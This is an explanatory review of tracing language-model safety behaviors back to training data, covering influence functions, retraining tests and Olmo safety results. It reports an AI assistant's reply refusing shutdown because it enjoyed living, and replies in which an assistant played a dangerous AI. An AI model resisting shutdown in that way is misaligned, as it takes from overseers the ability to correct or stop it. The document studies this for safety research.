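# Whether the data origin of a safety behavior predicts how it generalizes

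## What it means to trace a safety behavior to training data

Training-data attribution is the attempt to identify which training texts led a language model to behave in a certain way. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a message spreading lies about a business competitor, and the model declines. An auditor with access to the model and its training data wants to find the examples that led to the refusal. It may come mainly from thousands of nearly identical dialogues in which any request resembling a smear gets the reply "I can't help with that", or from essays, court reports and arguments about the harm lies do. It could easily come from a mixture of these, along with many minor influences nobody would have guessed.

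A safety behavior is something a model does that its developers want for safety, such as declining a harmful request or accepting shutdown. An origin claim is a statement that the behavior came mainly from a certain set or kind of data. People might use an origin claim to predict how a behavior will generalize, expecting a refusal learned from varied material about harm to hold up in unfamiliar situations and one learned from near-copies of a template to fail there. Whether such a prediction can be trusted at all depends first on what the tracing measures.

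### The stages of training

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and each stage has its own data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies, some of them refusals. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader or automatic checker scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training in this order, with two further rounds of base training between pretraining and fine-tuning.

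The Olmo developers also published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so outsiders can track how its safety changes. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave harmful requests to twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints and had another model judge whether each answer gave real assistance. On one set of requests, SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time. The rate for the Instruct version was 3.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9 percent at the end of training. On a second set, AILuminate, the corresponding rates were 35.4, 4.8 and 9.8 percent. Preference training had raised the rate, and reinforcement learning did not bring it back down to its level after fine-tuning.

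*Where do LLM values come from*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports much the same pattern using a different method. It ranks 265 values by how strongly the model's answers favor each, and finds that the Instruct model becomes safer during supervised fine-tuning and less safe during preference training, then changes little during reinforcement learning. The post suggests that reinforcement learning had little effect because Olmo's version rewarded only answers that a program could verify.

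The auditor therefore has to decide which training stage to search, and the datasets are large. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Two of its safety collections, CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, supply about 60,000 of those examples and 14,000 of those pairs. A refusal may also have come from data that isn't labeled as safety data.

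### Gradients and the influence score

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts a piece of text, and it is higher when the model gives that text a lower probability. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training on an example moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to that example's gradient.

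To trace a refusal to training data, an auditor needs to express it as a number. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) uses the log-probability that the model assigns to the words "I can't". *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the log-probability of whole replies over a set of prompts that illustrate the behavior. The second measure is more robust because a model can decline in many ways, and a single opening phrase captures only some of them. The prompt and reply being studied, or the set of such pairs, are called the query.

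The best-known way to score training examples against a query is the influence function, a tool from robust statistics of the 1970s. It addresses a counterfactual. If one training example counted slightly more, how would the trained parameters shift, and what would the shift do to the query? Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, brought the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. For a query *q* and a training example *z*, the influence score is

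$$\text{score}(z) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last term, ∇L(z), is the training-example gradient, the pull just described. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the total training loss, or how quickly the loss steepens as the parameters leave their trained values. Where the curvature is high, moving the parameters quickly raises the training loss, so an extra pull shifts them only slightly. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian accounts for this and gives the estimated shift in the parameters, apart from its sign. The first term, ∇L(q), is the query gradient, which converts the shift into a change in the loss on the query.

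A positive score predicts that giving *z* more weight would make the refusal more probable; a negative score predicts the reverse. (Grosse and colleagues print a minus sign in front. It cancels when the measured quantity is the log-probability of the reply, because that quantity falls as the loss rises.)

A model with two parameters shows why the middle term matters. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 2), and two training examples, *a* and *b*, have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). Without a correction for curvature, the score is the dot product of the query and training gradients, which is 1×2 + 2×0 = 2 for *a* and 1×0 + 2×2 = 4 for *b*, so *b* looks twice as influential. Now suppose the curvature is 1 along the first parameter and 4 along the second, written diag(1, 4). Multiplying a training gradient by the inverse leaves its first entry unchanged and divides its second by four. The gradient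 of *a* stays at (2, 0), while that of *b* shrinks to (0, 0.5).

| Training example | Gradient | Plain dot product | Gradient after curvature correction | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| *b* | (0, 2) | 4 | (0, 0.5) | 1 |

Accounting for curvature reverses the order of the examples. The query is more sensitive to the second parameter, but the rest of the data constrain that parameter four times as strongly. An auditor who ignored the curvature would name a different example as the main source of the refusal.

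With a real model, the output is a ranking of the whole training set. Luo and colleagues give an example from a behavior close to refusal, declining to answer what nobody can know. Their query pairs a question about how long it will be before AI takes over the world with a reply that there is too little information. One of the top-ranked training examples is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a reply declining because Alice is fictional. One of the bottom-ranked examples is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar, with a fairly confident answer. Researchers call the top examples "helpful" and the bottom ones "harmful", but the words refer only to the predicted effect on the query, so an innocent question about music can be "harmful".

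Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language companion to the work by Grosse and colleagues, reports that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence, but that each text in it has very little. A behavior can therefore seldom be traced to a single text. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that any ranking of texts by influence has a top entry, so the existence of a highest-scoring example does not by itself explain the behavior.

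### Cheaper methods

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries. Nobody can store a matrix that large, let alone invert it, so every practical method drops or approximates part of the calculation.

- Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly, as in the table's plain dot product.
- EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues use, keeps the curvature but treats each layer of the network separately and builds each layer's part from two much smaller matrices.
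- Probe-based attribution finds a direction in the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing text) that stands for a trait, and scores training examples by how far they point that way.
- Activation-based retrieval skips the trait and returns the training examples whose activations lie closest to those of the query.

Some methods compare texts without examining the model itself, using either embeddings from a separate model or counts of shared words.

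In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on 1,000 training examples. The full influence function took 1,161 seconds, while comparing activations with a trait direction took 57. They also show that the faster score can be derived from an influence function by replacing the Hessian, and then a second matrix that links the two inputs, with the identity matrix. Each replacement discards the kind of information that reversed the order of *a* and *b*.

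*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) explains that gradient methods and activation methods both multiply two vectors together, but that the activation vectors, which take less compute, do not reflect how training changed the model. In the survey *Interpretation Meets Safety*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) hold that similarity between activations can find related data without establishing that the data caused the behavior.

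The choice of method matters because different methods rank the training data differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven models and five tasks, grouping the methods by whether they use gradients, activations, text embeddings or shared words. Methods within a group agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Agreement between groups was low and varied with the task, but the pattern was stable across models, which makes random noise an unlikely explanation. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the groups measure different, partly overlapping kinds of influence. A claim about a behavior's origin is therefore incomplete unless it names the method used.

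### Counterfactual retraining

An attribution score predicts how a model's behavior would change if its training data were different. Counterfactual retraining tests that prediction directly by training the model again with the attributed data removed, added or changed, and checking whether the behavior changes too.

The request about a competitor comes from a case where researchers did this. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, examines OLMo 2 7B, an earlier relative of the Olmo 3 models. The model refuses the bare request both before and after preference training. When the request includes a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, the model still refuses before preference training but complies after it. On 120 real user prompts of this type, the rate of harmful answers rose sharply after preference training.

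Xiao and Aranguri averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing replies, then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how well they matched that average. The top-ranked pairs included ones in which the preferred reply complied with an offensive request and the rejected reply declined. When they removed the top 30,000 pairs and repeated the preference training from the same starting checkpoint, the harmful behavior fell by 63 percent. It fell by 78 percent when they kept the pairs but swapped the labels. These retraining results are much stronger evidence about the behavior's origin than the ranking alone, because they show what happens when the data is removed or relabeled.

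A drop in the behavior after removing 30,000 examples needs a comparison, because removing any 30,000 might cause a drop. The usual control is to remove the same number at random. Luo and colleagues also start every run from the same base model and present the data in the same order, so that reshuffling cannot account for a difference. In different runs, they delete the selected examples, double their weight, or keep the prompts and rewrite the replies.

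The most literal way to trace a behavior to training data is to remove one example at a time and retrain, which takes a new training run for each example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes two methods that need fewer runs. Datamodels train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which examples were present; each coefficient serves as that example's influence. TRAK approximates the same result with gradients from a few trained models. Even datamodels take far too much compute for a large chatbot, so auditors usually score the examples first and retrain once or twice, if at all. Retraining is worth the compute because scores describe tiny changes around the finished model and can miss what retraining does. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*,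 Rosser and Lee found that for most behaviors they tried, no attribution method beat random removal.

### Carrying over and retention

A safety behavior can generalize in two senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The behavior carries over if it appears in situations unlike those in the training data, which researchers call out of distribution. Researchers test this by changing the situation while keeping the model's parameters fixed. Retention is how much of the behavior survives later training on other data. They measure it by comparing the model's behavior in the same situation before and after that training.

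Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in the OpenAI paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. To test alignment generalization, they rewarded good conduct in conversations about health and then measured conduct on unrelated tasks. To test persistence, they took a model that had learned good conduct across several domains, trained it further on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, and measured how much of the good conduct remained. Their "persistence" is somewhat broader than retention because it also includes resistance to hostile prompts, which don't change the model's parameters.

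OLMo 2 shows how easily a failure to retain a behavior can be mistaken for a failure to generalize. The earlier checkpoint refused both bare requests and requests with a word limit. Preference training then removed the refusal of requests with a word limit but left the refusal of bare requests intact. Someone who tested only the later checkpoint would naturally think the refusal had never generalized and suspect fine-tuning data with too little variety, when the data responsible came from a different stage than the data that had taught the refusal.

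An influence score is calculated for one query and one set of model parameters. An unfamiliar situation is a different query, and later training changes the parameters, so the score alone is not enough to determine whether a safety behavior will generalize to new situations or persist through further training.

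## The argument from origin to generalization

Researchers often draw conclusions about generalization from the training examples ranked highest for a query. The model may be matching words if those examples share only wording with the query, but it may have learned something more general if they share a subject or a method. Researchers used this reasoning early on to check whether a model was taking a shortcut on a language test.

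### Right answers from shared words

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on 10,000 sentence pairs from a collection that covers ten genres, and it judged 84.6 percent of new pairs correctly. Other researchers had already used a set of sentence pairs called HANS to find evidence that such models tend to answer "it follows" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. In every HANS pair, all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first, but the second sentence follows in only half of the pairs.

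HANS revealed a tendency to use word overlap across many answers. Han and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had used it for a particular answer. They reasoned that if it had, the training examples that most influenced that answer should have high overlap too. In one case the model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". A model could get this right either by having learned how the passive works or by counting shared words. The most influential training examples had little to do with the test pair in content, but the two sentences in each had many words in common, and in one example they were identical.

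They measured the pattern by plotting each training example's influence against its word overlap and fitting a quadratic curve. A larger coefficient means high overlap is more common among examples with strong influence in either direction. The coefficient averaged about 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary pairs, so the model appeared to rely on overlap much less in ordinary text. Adding "not" to the second sentence of a HANS pair cut the coefficient from about 0.0031 to 0.0005. Because the apparent origin of the model's judgments changed with the input, it is risky to attribute an ability to a single origin.

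Retraining supported the scores. Removing the most positively influential tenth of the data lowered the model's confidence in its answers by 11.6 percent on average, while removing a random tenth made almost no difference. Even so, Han and colleagues say that finding a shortcut among the top examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model used it. They also already knew about the weakness from HANS and only had to explain it, an advantage that an auditor of a safety behavior usually lacks.

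### An assistant that refused shutdown

Grosse and colleagues applied similar reasoning to a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to shutdown, saying it enjoyed living and learning. Such a refusal is the opposite of a safety behavior, but the same reasoning applies to wanted and unwanted conduct. They scored pretraining text for four models of different sizes.

For the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of tokens with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or no connection with it in meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies and another about a coalition government in Israel. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences shared few words with the query but had a common theme. In one, a spaceship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. In another,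 a man near death in a desert struggles to survive.

According to Anthropic's companion article, if a model answered by splicing together pieces of its training data, the influential sequences should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. Influential sequences that share only a theme with the answer would suggest that the model has acquired higher-level concepts.

Two checks make this reading more credible. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish and measured how strongly the top ten English sequences influenced the translations. The influence was negligible for the smallest model and grew with model size. Shared words are unlikely to explain influence across languages. They also ran the method on six famous passages that the assistant could complete from memory, and in every case the top sequences contained the passage itself. Since the method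 can find copies when they exist, its failure to find near-copies of the shutdown reply is some evidence that the reply was not memorized.

Another method also gives some support to the contrast between small and large models. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that token overlap dominates in Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. But by its own assessment, both its method and EK-FAC perform poorly on that model, so some of the overlap may come from inaccurate scores. Grosse and colleagues, in contrast, may have tilted their displayed lists toward shared themes by usually leaving out sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens. They left these out because they tended to look irrelevant, but did not know whether they were errors or real influences.

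Grosse and colleagues also examined two other replies in which the assistant seemed to play a dangerous AI: a plan for making huge numbers of paperclips, and a stated goal of becoming superintelligent. For the largest model, the most influential training sequences for these replies were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI. The researchers concluded that the assistant was imitating descriptions of how AIs behave, at a high level of abstraction, rather than planning how to reach a goal. If it had been planning, they would have expected texts about complex plans among the most influential sequences, and they found none. They call this weak evidence, since a planning ability might draw on so many examples that no single one ranked near the top.

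The difference between imitation and planning matters for predicting behavior. A model that imitates might resist shutdown when the conversation resembles a science fiction story but accept it during routine maintenance, while one that plans might resist whenever shutdown would interfere with its goal. Either model could have learned its behavior from varied texts on related themes.

The study that found abstract themes also found that word order sharply limits influence. For the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", an invented fact, rewordings kept their influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, influence fell to near zero. The little that remained came from the name alone, since a text containing the name without the office had at least as much influence. Translation showed the same effect. One passage of English sentences followed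 by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query, but only 0.030 with the Mandarin first, close to the 0.020 for Mandarin alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a network's lower layers process the words already seen, while its upper layers form detailed predictions. Training on a sentence that begins with the name would therefore change how the model processes the name but not how it predicts the name. They add that a model might still learn to handle both orders in ways the scores miss. They did not test word order on the shutdown reply. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model with abstract influences will cope with every simple rearrangement.

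Grosse and colleagues computed the scores on four pretrained models, but the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of them. They say the scores concern how such a reply entered the model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant gave it. This gap is especially serious for safety behaviors, because in the Olmo 3 models most of the fall in unsafe answers came with supervised fine-tuning, which the scores leave out.

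### Procedures for solving math problems

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) made a parallel inference about reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their account, a model that retrieves stored answers should depend heavily on a few documents that contain them, whereas a model that reasons in a generalizable way should draw a little from each of many documents. The same documents should then help with many questions of the same kind.

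"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" scored 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were about two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or linear equations.

| Finding | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
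|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The data did contain steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic reasoning questions, but in documents that ranked below the top 500. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers, whereas most factual questions showed no such correlation. When Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, the correlation mostly disappeared, though some of it did seem to come from the formatting of the steps.

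As predicted, individual documents mattered less for reasoning than for facts. Unexpectedly, though, in the larger model the influence on reasoning was slightly more concentrated in the top documents than the influence on facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, and they also allow that the result may be noise. Either explanation could be right, but if spread-out influence would have counted as evidence of general reasoning, this result should count at least a little against it.

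They scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so they also discuss the rival explanation that the models might have retrieved answers from rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and simple arithmetic should not depend on rare sources. Like Grosse and colleagues, they left out the fine-tuning data, although fine-tuned models had written the answers.

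Their results hint that an ability with a broader origin may still work on unfamiliar problems, though the study was not designed to test this. The correlations were strongest for slope questions in the larger model, and that model was also most robust on slope questions. To keep its accuracy on linear equations above 80 percent, they had to restrict the questions to ones with positive answers. Two tasks in one model are far too few to establish a link between origin and robustness.

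*Explaining undesirable model behavior*, a later forum post by researchers at the Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI, extends the idea to safety testing. It recommends using influence functions to distinguish generalization from memorization, so that safety evaluations remain trustworthy.

### Four premises

According to this argument, a safety behavior such as refusal will generalize if it has a broad origin, meaning that the model learned it from varied sources related to it by meaning and not by wording. It will not generalize if it has a templated origin, meaning that the model learned it from near-copies of one another or of the tested case. Both predictions rest on four premises.

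1. Auditors can sort the sources of a behavior into broad and templated ones.
2. Broad and templated data teach rules that carry over differently.
3. Attribution finds the data that the behavior depends on.
4. The rule the model now uses is the one that such data would teach.

If any of them is false, the prediction may still come true, but the origin claim gives no good reason to believe it.

**Sorting the sources.** A thousand refusals that end with the same sentence but respond to very different requests are templated if one compares the replies and varied if one compares the requests. The choice of which part of the model to score can make a similar difference. When Grosse and colleagues restricted the scores for the superintelligence reply to the upper layers, the top text was about companies that learn fast enough to "survive and thrive", a phrase from the reply. When they used only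 the middle layers, the top text was an essay on machines that would disable their own off switch. If no way of sorting is clearly right, an auditor can get either prediction by changing the measure. "Telling a broad origin from a templated one" covers attempts to measure the difference.

**What each kind of data teaches.** Knowing which data produced a refusal helps an auditor predict behavior in unfamiliar situations only if rules learned from broad and templated data differ in how well they carry over. The premise makes two claims, that models learn brittle rules from templated data and that they learn robust ones from broad data, and either could be false alone. The model that Han and colleagues studied learned from ten genres of text and still seems to have picked up a crude rule about shared words. The relevant experiments are in "Does formulaic safety data produce brittle behavior?",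 "Does data about principles produce behavior that carries over?" and "Narrow data with wide effects, and the same data with different effects".

If attribution picks out the wrong examples, sorting them correctly doesn't help the auditor. Kowal and colleagues argue that scores based on a single test example often favor training data that looks like the query over data that causes the behavior. A broad origin could then look templated, and the auditor would distrust a sound refusal. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because the auditor would trust a brittle refusal if the listed examples only happened to look thematic. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property under study, and that a high score can come from another feature that tends to occur alongside it. "Do attribution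 scores find the data a behavior depends on?" examines such tests.

Even a correct account of which data mattered may not describe the rule the model now follows. Later training can replace a rule, as preference training partly did to OLMo 2's refusals. A model can also learn a simpler rule than the one its data seem to illustrate. If every essay about defamation in the training data mentioned a lawsuit, the model might learn to refuse when lawsuits come up, even if the essays varied in other ways. An auditor who read the essays would expect the model to refuse based on harm, but it might help spread a rumor about a neighbor when no lawsuit was mentioned. The section "Does the origin reveal the mechanism?" covers evidence about the rule itself.

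### Forward and backward inference

Researchers can reason from data to behavior or from behavior back to data. In forward inference, they choose the data, train a model and observe how it behaves. For instance, they might train one copy of a model on refusals with varied arguments and another on refusals that follow a template, keep everything else the same, and test both in unfamiliar situations. Because they know how the data differed, they don't have to infer which data caused the behavior, and the result bears directly on whether the two kinds of data teach different rules.

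In backward inference, an auditor starts with a behavior in a finished model, infers which data produced it, and then predicts what the model will do in an untested situation. This is harder than forward inference because many different datasets could have produced the same refusal, and a finished chatbot has been through several stages of training on millions of examples. A forward experiment may show that templates usually produce brittle refusals without showing that a particular refusal came from templates.

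Simple arithmetic shows how much can be lost on the way back. Let *p*<sub>T</sub> be the chance that a refusal learned from templated data fails in an unfamiliar situation, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance for one learned from broad data. Let *a* be the chance that the auditor's label, "templated" or "broad", is correct. Let *r* be the chance that the model still uses the rule its data taught; if it does not, assume that origin makes no difference to failure. For simplicity, let *a* and *r* be the same for both labels. Refusals labeled templated will then fail more often than those labeled broad by

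$$r\,(2a-1)\,(p_T-p_B)$$

Suppose forward experiments showed that 80 percent of templated refusals fail and 20 percent of broad ones do, a gap of 60 percentage points. If 70 percent of the auditor's labels are correct and every model still uses the rule it learned, refusals labeled templated fail 0.7×80 + 0.3×20 = 62 percent of the time and those labeled broad fail 38 percent of the time, so the gap shrinks to 24 points. If only half of the refusals still depend on the original rule, it shrinks further, to 12. If the labels are right only half the time, the gap disappears. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why an auditor's prediction can be weak even when forward experiments give a strong result.

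Auditors can strengthen an inference from a behavior back to its training data by removing that data and retraining. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for grammar. They trained five small language models on Wikipedia and looked for sentences that helped the models learn each of 15 grammatical phenomena without containing the phenomenon itself. For each phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences of this kind and retrained from the same starting parameters with the same data order. In every model and for every phenomenon, accuracy fell more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen for shared vocabulary lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones.

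Dai and colleagues thus confirmed that their models depended on data that attribution had found, which is the third premise. They used the same types of sentence to test the models as to compute the scores, so they did not test whether what the models learned would carry over to unfamiliar types.

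## Telling a broad origin from a templated one

An auditor who wants to predict how a refusal will generalize first has to decide whether its origin is broad or templated. "Broad" covers four properties that may not occur together: how much wording the sources share with the tested case, how much the sources differ from one another, how concentrated the influence is, and whether the sources show an action or give reasons for it.

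### Four properties and their measures

Search engines measure shared wording with a standard formula, BM25, which works just as well on training data. It adds up a weight for each word that a text shares with the tested case, and rarer words weigh more. In the version that Grosse and colleagues use, a word found in 100 of a million texts weighs about 9.2, and one found in 950,000 weighs about 0.05. A shared "defamation" therefore counts far more than a shared "the", but an essay that uses "libel" instead scores nothing for the similar meaning. Grosse and colleagues used BM25 to narrow the search for sources of the shutdown reply to 10,000 candidates. They warn that this step biases the results because it can exclude sources related only by meaning.

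Self-BLEU is a common measure of variety among the sources. BLEU scores how closely one text matches others in its words and phrases. *PBBQ* (2025), a paper on a Persian dataset for testing social bias, explains that Self-BLEU scores each text against all the rest and takes the average, so a higher value means less variety. File compression gives a faster estimate, since repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares many diversity scores and recommends reporting Self-BLEU, a compression ratio and the repetition of long phrases together, because they correlate only weakly with one another.

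All of these can miss a template when its wording varies but its grammatical structure stays the same. "I can't help with forging a passport" and "I won't assist in poisoning a well" share few words, but their parts of speech match one for one. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) handles this by replacing each word with its part of speech before compressing the text.

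Concentration is the share of total influence that comes from the top examples. In a model with 22 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. Concentrated influence doesn't have to mean a narrow source. In Ruis and colleagues' larger model, the top document for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question, so the concentration may be noise.

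No formula distinguishes texts that show an action from texts that give reasons for it, so people or a language model have to read and sort them. Ruis and colleagues had a larger model search the top 500 documents for answers to each question. It found every answer they had found by hand, and some they had missed. A safety auditor could sort texts into bare refusals, refusals with a reason, and discussions of harm without a refusal. Some texts would be hard to classify. "I can't help with that because it could hurt someone" gives a reason, but if the same clause ends every refusal in the dataset, it may be just another part of the template.

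### Two hard cases

Suppose one developer trains a model on 5,000 very different harmful requests, all answered with the same refusal, and another trains a model on a thousand copies of a single essay about why lies damage people. Both models then refuse a harmful request unlike any in their training data, and the first does so in the fixed wording it learned.

| Property | Varied requests, one fixed refusal | One essay, a thousand copies |
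|---|---|---|
| Wording shared with the tested case | Low in the request, complete in the reply | Low |
| Variety among the sources | High in the requests, none in the replies | None |
| Concentration of influence | Thin across thousands of examples | Thin across the copies, total in one distinct text |
| Action or reasons | Action | Reasons |

The copied essay counts as templated because its sources are near-copies of one another, even though it relates to the refusal by meaning and would look broad to anyone who read only one copy. The fixed refusal is harder to classify. A model has to recognize an unfamiliar request as harmful to refuse it, so variety in the requests probably matters more for this test than variety in the replies. But an influence score for a refusal usually measures the probability of the reply, so training examples with the same reply tend to score higher. The auditor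 would see a list of identical refusals and could easily overlook how varied the requests are. "Does formulaic safety data produce brittle behavior?" covers whether such refusals turn out brittle.

Concentration is misleading in both cases unless the auditor groups the copies first. It is safer to report all four properties, separately for requests and replies, and to say which ones the prediction relies on.

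### Direct and indirect evidence in grammar

The grammar experiment by Dai and colleagues is the most careful attempt to sort sources by explicit rules. For each grammatical phenomenon, they divided 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences into those that contain it, which are direct evidence, and the rest. Indirect evidence is whatever in the rest still helps the model learn the phenomenon.

One of the 15 phenomena concerns words like "themselves". In "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", the pronoun must agree with "actresses", not the nearer "Alice". A sentence counts as direct evidence if it has such a pronoun and a relative clause inside the subject. "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has the pronoun but no relative clause, so it can only be indirect evidence.

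To score the sentences, Dai and colleagues used several hundred pairs per phenomenon, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical version of a sentence. The margin *m* is the log-probability of the grammatical version minus that of the other. The quantity they traced was the average of

$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A pair affects the gradient in proportion to σ(−*m*), which is 0.5 when the model is undecided and less than 0.02 when the margin *m* is 4. The scores therefore favor sentences that help where the model is weak. Dai and colleagues also divided each score by the size of the sentence's gradient, after correcting for curvature, to keep sentences with unusually large gradients from dominating the list. The 60,000 indirect sentences they removed for each phenomenon made up about 2.5 percent of the corpus.

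The extra loss of accuracy compared with random removal ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Five phenomena had enough direct evidence to compare four removals of equal size. The table gives accuracy on new pairs after each removal, averaged over the five models.

| Phenomenon | Random sentences | Sentences with shared words (BM25) | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
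|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of subject and verb | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 76.5% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| Agreement across a phrase such as "of lights" | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Passive verbs | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| Phrases such as "at least" and "more than" | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 40.1% |

Removing sentences chosen for their shared words had almost no effect here, so shared vocabulary is a poor guide to what these models depended on. The comparison with direct evidence is less fair because Dai and colleagues removed the most influential indirect sentences but chose the direct ones at random and removed only some of them. They removed 87 percent of the direct sentences for agreement across a relative clause, where accuracy fell clearly, and 13 percent for agreement across a phrase, where it barely moved. The direct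 sentences left in the corpus may have made up for the ones removed.

The indirect evidence mostly shares structure with its phenomenon. Its average score on BM25, a measure of shared wording, was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences. It met the structural conditions in the filters at a median of 4.7 times the random rate, across the 11 phenomena where this comparison made sense. The evidence was also specific to its phenomenon, since removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered scores by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another phenomenon's. Judged by shared wording, these abilities therefore have a broad origin, and retraining confirms that the models depended on it.

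Even with rules this explicit, the verdict depends on how many of the top-ranked sentences an auditor reads. For sentences with "there is" or "there are", direct evidence made up 90 percent of the top 100 sentences, 61 percent of the top 1,000 and 15 percent of the top 60,000. An auditor would call the origin templated after reading the first hundred, but broad after sorting the whole group. Researchers who judge an origin by reading usually stop at a few hundred texts.

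The filters also let some direct evidence through. One filter matches "those" with a plural noun only if the noun is on a fixed list, so "those products" passed as indirect evidence because "products" wasn't on it. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how often this happened. Some of the largest drops are also hard to interpret. Accuracy on one phenomenon fell to 6.3 percent. Losing the ability would only have reduced it to about 50 percent, the rate for guessing, so the model had come to prefer the wrong sentence. Dai and colleagues suggest that for phenomena the models had barely learned, removal may only shift preferences tied to the template behind the test sentences.

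The grammar experiment would be harder to repeat for safety behaviors. Linguists can define a passive verb, and a parser can find most examples of one, but nobody has a comparable rule for texts that contain "refusing to help someone do harm". Reasonable auditors could disagree about whether a news report on a pharmacist who turned away a forged prescription is direct or indirect evidence for a chatbot's refusal. The grammar models also had only 67 million parameters and went through one stage of training on one corpus, whereas a chatbot's refusals can come from several stages. Even at that size, the experiment required 275 models and about 5,700 hours of GPU time. It is good evidence that a claim about a behavior's origin can be made precise and tested where a theory of the subject already exists, but for safety behaviors that theory would have to be developed first.

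### How the query shapes the verdict

Dai and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs, but auditors often start from one reply. Kowal and colleagues attribute the bias toward look-alike data to using a single reply, since many of its words are unrelated to the behavior under study. They base this partly on earlier work in which keyword search rivaled influence methods at finding the source of a fact. They also cite the word-overlap study by Han and colleagues, which supports their explanation less well because it measured overlap between the two sentences of each training pair, not between a training pair and the tested one.

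Their remedy, Concept Influence, changes what the score measures. Researchers start, as in probe-based attribution, from a direction *v* that stands for a trait, such as "evil". For a query *q* with activations *a*(*q*), they then compute

$$f_v(q) = v \cdot a(q)$$

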